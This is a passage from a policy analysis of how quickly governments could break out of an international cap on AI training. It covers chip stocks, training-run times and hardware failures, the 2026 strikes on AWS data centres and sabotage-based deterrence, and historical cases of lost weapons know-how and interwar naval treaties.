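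Most companies build more slowly than xAI, which brought one site to 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable clusters took other companies around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, and the lower figure is xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt in February 2026. In April the site had 560,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch AI expected by July, so xAI was probably behind its 12-month plan. In a war, a government could skip the permits and commandeer generators, but data centers would compete with the army for electricians and transformers.

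Scrapping the hardware would set a country back much further. If a treaty destroyed the chips but spared the factories, whoever controlled the factories could start again fairly soon, because some of the same processes would still be in use for smartphone chips. Six months to a year seems plausible for the first 100,000 chips. If the factories were destroyed too, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding would take a decade or more. They give no calculation, but the estimate is believable because only two or three companies make some of the essential parts. A government at war might have something usable sooner, since it would spend heavily and accept worse chips.

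| What the limit did | What has to happen | Rough time before large-scale training can start |
|---|---|---|
| Left chips running with fast cables | Clear other work and load the data | Days |
| Left chips running with slow cables | Refit the network | Weeks to a few months |
| Locked the chips | Defeat the locks | Unknown |
| Scattered the chips | Collect them and build a data centre | 4 months at best; 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt |
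| Scrapped the chips, kept the factories | Make new chips | 6 to 12 months |
| Scrapped both | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more |

The times for scattering and for scrapping both come from published figures. The others are estimates.

### How long a training run takes

Once the chips are ready, the length of the run is its total FLOP divided by the chips' combined FLOP per second in practice. The table below assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of it. The MIRI draft assumes a faster number format and 50 per cent of peak speed, so its estimate for 16 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP is two years, compared with five years in the table. The sizes of the named sites come from Epoch AI.

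| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 130,000 (Alibaba's Zhangbei, January 2026) | 5 hours | 111 days |
| 760,000 (Meta's Prometheus, May 2026) | 55 minutes | 19 days |
| 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) | 11 minutes | 4 days |

A state with 100,000 chips could therefore pass the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a working day. It would gain little, because many of the models already in its reserve took more computation to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat the training of GPT-4 about 23 times a month. Under the assumptions above, this implies that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took roughly 17 times as much computation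 as the ceiling allows.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is closer to what a government would need for a model worth breaking a treaty over, and the strongest models of 2026 may have used more. The run takes nearly five months on 100,000 chips, which gives a rival time to notice and respond. It takes under three weeks on the largest site in the table that existed in 2026, and four days on the one planned for 2028. So if a treaty caps training but doesn't limit construction, breakout gets faster every year even if every party complies.

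The table also shows how unequal the rivals might be. The largest American site would finish the run in 19 days and the Chinese one in 111, about three months later. Schell's and Mazarr's arguments depend on rivals being able to rebuild at about the same speed. But Epoch AI's list covers mostly American sites and may omit larger Chinese ones.

The quickest way to get a better model is probably to improve an existing one. Further training with 10^25 FLOP, 100 times what the MIRI draft allows for existing models, would take 100,000 chips about three days.

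These times leave out most of the work around a training run. Developers have to prepare the data, although a cap on training doesn't forbid doing that in advance. They also run many smaller experiments to find settings that work. After years under a cap, nobody would have tried those settings at full scale, and the first attempt might well fail. If the experiments and one abandoned attempt together used as much computing as the final run, 145 days would become 290. Post-training and military tests would then take more time.

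Chips also break down during the run. Usually all of them must work at once, so a single failure stops the run until the software restarts it from the last saved copy. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, expect a failure every 18 minutes when Meta trains a model on that many GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips). A restart can take 10 minutes, which leaves 8 in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Their new method divides the GPUs into groups so that the rest keep training while one recovers, which raises the share to 80 per cent.

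If the assumed 40 per cent of full speed applies only while training is under way, the 145-day run would take about 11 months with the usual method and six months with Meta's. A team that had not managed such a run for years would probably take closer to 11 months at first.

### How a fleet of chips ages

Most interruptions do not destroy a chip. Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of interruptions in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU memory caused 23 per cent and faulty GPU computation 7 per cent. Other causes included software bugs, maintenance and miscellaneous events such as system reboots. Engineers can fix many of these problems with a restart or a spare part.

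The data still allow a pessimistic estimate of permanent losses, if we assume that every interruption traced to a GPU's own memory or processor (31 per cent of the total) permanently disabled one GPU. At one failure every 18 minutes, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have 29,200 failures a year and lose about 9,200 GPUs, or 9 per cent. The 32,000-GPU run had a lower failure rate, 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 eight-GPU servers, which on the same assumption gives a loss of about 3 per cent a year.

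| Years without new chips | Fleet left at 3% loss a year | Fleet left at 9% loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 5 | 86% | 62% |
| 10 | 74% | 39% |

Losses in the first years would probably be smaller than this, since many faulty GPUs work again after a reset. Losses could grow later as parts wear out. Newer chips are not necessarily sturdier. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors occur about three times as often on the H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

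An ageing fleet of AI chips becomes unable to train models before it becomes unable to run them. Training chips often work in tightly linked groups, and one failed chip can idle the rest of its group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates 32,000 GPUs and finds that when 0.1 per cent have failed, a cluster arranged in groups of 64 can use only 94 per cent of its GPUs. The simulation assumes that owners replace broken hardware within three to five days. If production had stopped years earlier, they would have to take parts from other machines. An old model can run on a few servers, so the failure of other servers in the building has little effect on it.

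Owners now replace AI chips after a few years, partly because better ones appear. The MIRI draft restricts research on better designs, so owners would have less reason to upgrade and might keep their chips until they failed. The draft also lets factories make enough new chips to replace ageing ones, but it sets stricter rules for spare parts. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage components without permission. This stops a state from building a hidden cluster out of supposed scrap, but it would also leave honest owners with fewer spares if war interrupted supply.

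### Power, cables and Taiwan

War could immediately cut off the supply of new chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and think that only two or three plants support the process that most AI chips use. If fighting over Taiwan closed those plants, both rivals would have to rely mainly on the chips they already owned, though China's own chip industry and new factories elsewhere could add some. Since existing stocks would shrink slowly, the side that began with more chips could keep its advantage for years.

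Electricity is harder to protect than the chips, because an attacker can disable a data centre by hitting a substation miles away. Large countries have more room to reroute power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts of AI demand at about 25 per cent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 per cent in France and 90 per cent in Britain, and predicts that China and the United States would meet such demand more easily. In wartime, arms factories and hospitals would compete for the same supply.

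Undersea cables matter less for training at home, because even Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs occupies only a few neighbouring buildings. Losing the cables would hurt a country that rented chips abroad, as Chinese companies do in South-East Asia, or one whose forces overseas depended on models running at home.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places water from firefighting damaged more equipment.

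AWS divides each region into zones so that its customers can keep running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites simultaneously.

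In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also struck the Bahraini site months after the drones did, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed". The repeated attacks may partly explain the long outage there.

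The repairs have taken longer than the fastest new build, which took four months. AWS could serve its customers from other countries and had little reason to hurry back into a war zone. A government without data centres elsewhere might have made the repairs faster. The sites were also ordinary cloud facilities in small countries close to Iran. American and Chinese data centres would be farther from the enemy and have stronger air defences, but the enemy would have better weapons than Iran's.

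AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their data after the first zone failed, and most did so before the second failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A state could save its model weights in the same way, but moving 100,000 chips out of a damaged building would take much longer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think this vulnerability could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

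According to one argument, a state that races towards superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and could dominate them all if it keeps control. Other states would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it ends, and a government that knows this has little reason to begin.

Sabotage can escalate in stages. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Hackers or bribed insiders then damage it covertly, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. The next stages are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary.

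They also doubt that anyone could build a data centre that is safe from attack. They write that nothing can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long. At that rate, the record build time of four months would become 12 to 20 months, and a 12-month plan would become three to five years. The rival could sabotage the site at any point during construction.

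Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and a treaty without the threat of force would be ineffective. But sabotage could also support a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect a state to be less tempted to cheat if others could credibly disable its chips. That threat would supply some of the enforcement that the MIRI draft lacks if the United States or China cheated.

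Timing is the most serious difficulty for MAIM. A nuclear power can threaten to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM works only if the rival acts before the project succeeds, and a 19-day training run leaves little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying is easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would give access to most companies' projects. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Their answer is more convincing for a commercial laboratory, whose preparations would be visible for months, than for a closed military site.

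Each side might also misread what had happened. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. For example, Meta recorded 37 interruptions from numerical errors in its run on 32,000 GPUs, and engineers traced them to seven machines, sometimes after several days. A saboteur could imitate such faults, but a nervous government could also mistake ordinary wear for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody overreacts. That would help a government judge how serious an attack was, but only once it knew there had been one.

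Sabotage has little effect on finished models, because their owner can keep copies anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks where possible, but a nuclear power might still treat a missile on its soil as the start of a war.

Once fighting began, it would be hard for rivals to keep sparing data centres that merely serve consumers, as some hope inspections would let them do. A data centre that ran a stored model for the enemy's army would be a target whatever its civilian customers used it for.

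### How long the reserve would last under attack

The army could probably keep using stored models through the opening of a war between large powers. These models need only modest groups of chips, and Epoch AI's data include dozens of sites that could provide enough. An attacker would have to disable a great many of these sites to stop the army from using the models altogether.

Large-scale training is much more exposed. At the end of May 2026, only six sites in those data had 370,000 H100-equivalents or more, all in the United States. If a run lasted several months, an enemy would have that long to find a way to interrupt it. Saving copies often would limit the lost work, but the state would need another site of similar size to continue at the same speed.

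Scattering the chips or burying them would protect training better, and the Emirates are considering both for a large AI project, according to The Times of Israel. Either would weaken the peacetime arrangements. Scattering the chips would undo the consolidation in the MIRI draft, and burying them would break the agreement not to fortify data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make. But if a state kept its chips together and above ground, an enemy might destroy its capacity for large training runs in the first days of a war. A government that expected war would therefore have a strong reason to break the limit early and finish its new model before the fighting began.

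## Whether know-how survives a halt

Chips and electricity are of little use to a government without people who can run a large training project. If a limit kept those people from practising for years, they might lose some of their skill, and their documents might not be enough to recover it.

### The uninvention of nuclear weapons

The best-known argument that a halt can destroy know-how comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), in which the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi disputed the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Explicit knowledge, which people can write down, survives as long as somebody keeps a copy, but tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might die out. A country that wanted the bomb again would then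 have to reinvent part of it, even if it still had the old drawings.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the article in full. The article's evidence begins with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the physics was already known when the laboratory opened, but the staff had to learn how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, find crucibles that could hold molten plutonium, and detonate a whole shell of explosive at almost the same instant.

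MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They used their own judgement to decide which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. By one count, the country had only about fifty good designers.

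Other countries found the bomb hard to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a diagram and detailed description of the American design, but building the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain needed five years, even though it had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos who later helped write a manual from memory. Iraq bought furnaces, relevant computer programs and a press for shaping explosives, but had no workable design by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

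Some of this evidence has other explanations. The Soviet Union and Britain had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked, which is surprising if those countries lacked essential knowledge. The American designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

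They also admit that building the bomb again would be easier than building it the first time. A country would know that the bomb was possible and which designs had worked. It could hire engineers from nuclear power stations or from factories that make armour-piercing charges. A crude bomb might need much less skill than a modern arsenal, though nobody is known to have tried to build one that way. They therefore make only a modest claim, comparing tacit knowledge to friction that slows a country down and gives others more time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, together with breaking up the materials and institutions of the weapons complex.

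### Fogbank

The United States had trouble remaking one of its own warhead materials after a much shorter gap. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled all but a small pilot plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish the warhead in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

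*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, at an extra cost of $69 million. In March 2007 the agency had found faults in the final batches of material from its new plant, and an emergency effort failed to correct them in time. The NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

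GAO mostly blames bad management. The NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process in the new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. The agency also did less work in the pilot plant than it had planned, and it dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff and modern buildings. The two explanations overlap, since the agency planned badly partly because it underestimated how much it had forgotten. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

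The loss was also temporary. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the estimated cost of the W76 programme, and the Navy kept its old warheads in service in the meantime by replacing worn parts. An army waiting for its AI developers to relearn large-scale training could likewise keep using stored models, although a year's delay would matter far more in a war.

### What an AI team might forget

AI developers can write down more of their work than bomb makers can. A training program is already an exact set of instructions, while the parts a machinist makes always vary slightly. Developers can store the program with its data, settings and the logs of every failed run. The knowledge that remains tacit is mostly judgement about which small experiments predict how a large model will behave, and about when an expensive run is starting to go wrong.

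Bomb designers checked that kind of judgement with test explosions, and AI developers check it with large training runs, which a cap forbids. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American designers relied more on their computer programs and grew more confident in them, though they could not check them against explosions. A team that spent years planning a large training run without trying one could become overconfident in the same way.

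The two rivals' freeze lasts three years, which is short compared with the gap in Fogbank production, and most of the engineers would still be of working age. Under the MIRI draft they could practise on supervised runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, although a run of 5 × 10^26 is 500 times larger. They also learned their trade quickly, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. Relearning would probably take months after a three-year freeze. If the freeze lasted twenty years, a government might have the logs but nobody who could explain why the engineers made the choices recorded in them.

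### How fast rivals copied frontier methods

Rivals have recently copied new AI methods much faster than countries copied the atomic bomb. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and a description of its method. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests a similar speed.

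Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train an existing Chinese model for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model did better than o1-preview on some competition mathematics. At full speed, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time, which is 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft requires permission. But other developers had already done the expensive training of both models, and distillation would not have produced either of them from scratch.

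These examples show how quickly methods spread between teams that train models regularly and can study each other's products. A team that had done no large-scale training for years might be slower to pick them up. War would also make copying harder, because a state would stop selling the enemy access to its models. Spies might still steal a method or model weights, but they would be less likely to bring back the people who knew how to use them.

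### Secrecy and research bans

A government could try to slow this spread by law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. A second act in 1954 let officials share some of the information with companies so they could build nuclear power stations.

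In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and appeared to confirm some of Morland's guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. According to *Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the government dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created, violates the right to free speech.

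The research ban in the MIRI draft would raise the same legal question in the United States. The field's textbooks and code are already public, so the ban is aimed at new methods and can do little about existing ones. Article VIII also covers kinds of AI other than machine learning, which might need far fewer chips. The agreement's technical body could later move the boundary between supervised and banned research.

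Two of the article's rules would affect the reserve directly. The restrictions extend to methods that make frontier models more efficient to use, so an army might not be allowed to develop a more efficient way to run its stored models. The ban on teaching would keep experienced researchers from passing on forbidden skills to students. Over a long enough halt, this could produce the missing generation that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

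AI know-how is harder to lose than bomb-design know-how because more people have it. Scher and colleagues count thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, while the United States had about fifty good bomb designers in the late 1980s. So many people are unlikely to forget the same things at once. Some could also move abroad, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that even a few researchers could greatly strengthen a programme in a country outside the agreement. A party might also send its own researchers to such a country to work in secret.

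The team would make it illegal for citizens of member states to help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries. Governments would also fund jobs in safer research, so that hostile states would have to offer more to recruit former AI developers. Those jobs would incidentally keep the developers at home and in related work, where their own government could call on them in a war, much as Germany kept officers and engineers in practice under the Treaty of Versailles.

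Researchers who emigrated would still need advanced chips to continue their work. Britain had veterans of Los Alamos but still spent five years on its bomb, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. A country outside the agreement would face a similar obstacle if it hired good researchers but could not buy the chips.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Better methods would gradually reduce that obstacle. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates this from a second measure, how much better a model becomes when computation stays the same. The second measure shows how far the permitted models could improve under a cap on training.

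At that rate, a three-year freeze could still allow a 27-fold gain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. A cap with no research ban would prevent the 125-fold growth but not the 27-fold gain.

Later work suggests that the gain depends heavily on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives Ho and colleagues' estimate as a 22,000-fold gain over ten years but can account for only about 3,360-fold. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as low as 20-fold. The table converts these figures into steady annual rates.

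| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Starting-year equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.0 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.7 | 20 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3,360-fold in ten years | 2.3 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 20-fold in ten years, very small runs | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row is the least relevant to a cap as high as 10^24 FLOP. But it suggests that some past gains appeared only because developers kept building larger models. If a cap held size constant, progress might be slower than threefold a year.

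Progress also comes in jumps. The same study attributes 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design with the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A freeze could therefore hold for years and then lose much of its effect within months of a major advance.

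Inspectors would have to keep lowering their thresholds. The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, but after a 27-fold gain in efficiency, a single H100 could do more than those 16 could at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued, and they doubt anyone could monitor them all.

A state might also do banned research in secret, store the results and use them only when war came. With methods 27 times as efficient, the 145-day run on 100,000 chips would shrink to a little over five days. Such research would shorten breakout far more than another data centre would, and it would be easier to hide. However, the state would have been able to test its methods only on small runs, and methods that work at that scale sometimes fail on large runs.

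### AI models as a store of research skill

AI models can now do some of the work of AI researchers, which also weakens the nuclear comparison, because it assumes that only people can hold practical skill. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The first figure is weak evidence of who decided what to build, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate the second.

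OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*, saying it had built an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

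Outside researchers got a less favorable result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Two cases are a small sample, and Anthropic already had stronger models than Opus 4.8, but the reviewers knew the questions well and weren't grading their own product.

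For a state resuming work after a freeze, engineering may matter more than original research. The state would mostly want to repeat a kind of training run that had worked before, and a stored model could help rewrite old code for new chips, read the logs and explain errors to inexperienced staff. The early bomb programmes struggled most with engineering, which was the part the agents completed. But a project for a research paper is far smaller than a run on 100,000 chips, and nobody has published a test in which a model guided an inexperienced team through a run that large.

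A stored model would contain little information about its developer's secret methods unless they were in its training data. Before a limit took effect, the developer could train a last model on its own code, logs and failed experiments, which would preserve some knowledge its engineers had never written up. Inspectors who later saw that model running could not easily tell whether the developer was using it to answer customers or to help plan the next large training run.

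## What happened to earlier arms limits as war approached

No state has yet kept AI models and chips through a freeze and then used them in a war, so the best evidence about such a reserve comes from older weapons. Between 1919 and 1991, several governments kept the means to exceed arms limits they had accepted, either openly or in secret. Some later used those means, and the records show roughly how long that took.

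### Japan's convertible warships

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned battleships that they could barely afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty fixed the sizes of the British, American, Japanese, French and Italian battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and capped new capital ships at 35,000 tons. It also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns and capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the building halt to the end of 1936 and limited the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches.

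Japan responded with ships that it could upgrade later. In 1931 it began the four cruisers of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five turrets. The designers planned from the start for the navy to replace these turrets with 8-inch ones. Japan declared that each ship displaced 8,500 tons, but the true figure was about 11,000, which was over the Washington limit. When British naval intelligence passed on the official figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's head of ship design replied, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." The hulls were indeed weak. Their welds cracked during gunnery trials, and the repairs slowed the ships by 2 knots.

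Japan's navy began replacing the guns in 1939. The swap itself broke no agreement, because the Washington treaty and the London limits had both ended in December 1936, two years after Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty.

Japan also built three submarine tenders, which are supply ships for submarines, in such a way that it could turn them into aircraft carriers.

| Carrier | Earlier life | Conversion | First months of war service |
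|---|---|---|---|
| Zuihō | Tender *Takasaki*, launched June 1936 but never finished as a tender | Completed as a carrier in December 1940 | Stayed mostly in Japanese waters until June 1942 |
| Shōhō | Tender *Tsurugizaki*, in service from January 1939 | About a year, from early 1941 | American aircraft sank it in its first battle, in May 1942 |
| Ryūhō | Tender *Taigei*, completed March 1934 | Over 11 months, to November 1942; the plan allowed three | An American submarine torpedoed it on its first mission, in December 1942 |

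Each of the three converted ships carried about 30 aircraft. Ryūhō was slow and weakly built, and the navy used it mainly to ferry aircraft and train crews. Shōkaku, which Japan designed as a carrier after the treaties had lapsed, took three years and eight months to build and carried about 70 aircraft. Once ordered, a conversion could be finished more than two years sooner than a new carrier like Shōkaku, but the ship was smaller and weaker.

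Japan had more carriers and stronger cruisers in 1941 than it would have had without these preparations. But the end of the treaties also freed the United States to build, and it had far more industry. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent increase in the navy's size, and American yards completed more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended. The 5 to 3 ratio that Japanese officers resented had limited the United States more than Japan. The threat of matching rearmament that Schell described was real in this case, but it didn't deter Japan.

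### Britain's lost armour plants

Britain had led the world in building battleships, yet it struggled to resume building them. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* uses company records to show how abruptly the work had stopped. In October 1921 the steelmaker John Brown received orders for 9,700 tons of armour, enough to keep its plant busy for two years. The government suspended the orders in November, during the Washington conference, and later cancelled them. A competitor, Cammell Laird, dropped a £250,000 plan to modernise its armour department. Beardmore, a Scottish firm, had £4.2 million of orders by that November but carried out only £11,000 worth.

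The treaty was one of several causes. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* also describes mass cancellations when the war ended in 1918. From August 1919 the government told the armed services to plan on no major war for ten years, and by 1920 John Brown had decided it no longer needed its armour department. The new orders of 1921 might have saved the plants, but the treaty eliminated those orders.

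The Admiralty, which ran the navy, tried to preserve some armour-making capacity. In 1926 a member of Parliament pointed out that the treaty had left four of the country's five armour plants without a purpose. The minister replied that each manufacturer was getting a share of the remaining orders, at prices that allowed for the cost of producing small quantities, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 November 1926 vol 199 c1833* (1926). The following year he insisted that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 March 1927 vol 204 cc1232-3* (1927).

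These measures preserved less capacity than the Admiralty expected. According to *Factories and Plant*, a British official history, five firms had once been able to make over 60,000 tons of armour a year. The Admiralty subsidised 18,000 tons of that capacity at three of them. When rearmament began, the plants could not produce even the 18,000 tons, and the requirement for 1939 was almost 60,000. Heavy gun mountings took three years to make, and the country had half the capacity it needed. All three factories that made the largest guns had real difficulty restarting production. The guns were late enough to delay the new battleships on their own, but the mountings were at least as late.

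In October 1936, the newspaper report *NEW BATTLESHIPS* said the government was ordering 20,000 tons of armour, at a cost of £6 million, for two battleships. Those two ships alone needed more than a year's output from the capacity the subsidy was meant to preserve. The first, *King George V*, entered service in December 1940.

Specialised machines with no civilian customers were the hardest part of the reserve to keep. Ordinary shipyards survived better. *Factories and Plant* explains that their owners had no other use for the land and mostly left the equipment in place, whereas armament firms sold idle machines to free floor space. The Admiralty mothballed its dockyard at Rosyth in the mid-1920s, decided in 1938 to reopen it, and could use it for repairs within the first year of the war.

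Much of the later delay came from spending decisions. Spending on naval equipment rose from £20.9 million in the year to March 1934 to £82.9 million in the year to March 1939, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of another official history. But ministers repeatedly refused to pay for the fleet the Admiralty wanted, and until 1938 they told the services not to disturb normal trade. *Planning and Profits* (2018), a study of the British naval arms industry, notes that by 1937 the government could not move fast enough because plant and skilled workers were scarce.

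No treaty limited Britain's aircraft makers, but they met a similar obstacle. By 1938 they had enough buildings and machines. They then needed to triple their workforce from about 60,000 to 180,000 in four months and found that they could absorb only about 8 per cent more workers a month. At that rate, tripling takes more than 14 months:

1.08^n = 3, so n = ln 3 / ln 1.08 ≈ 14.3 months

An AI developer that kept its data centres but lost most of its staff might have the same problem, since experienced people have to train new staff while doing their own work.

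Slow production also limited how Britain could respond when others abandoned the rules. A second London treaty, in 1936, limited new battleships to 14-inch guns but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan refused to join, which it did. The United States then gave its next battleships 16-inch guns, but Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for *King George V* and its sister ships. Navy General Board, a naval history site, attributes the difference to politics, budget schedules, industrial capacity and the need to keep contractors in work.

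### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 imposed arms limits on a defeated Germany, whereas the Washington treaty was a bargain between victors. Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and forbade tanks, military aircraft, submarines and a general staff. Soldiers had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany couldn't train a large reserve by passing many men through the army.

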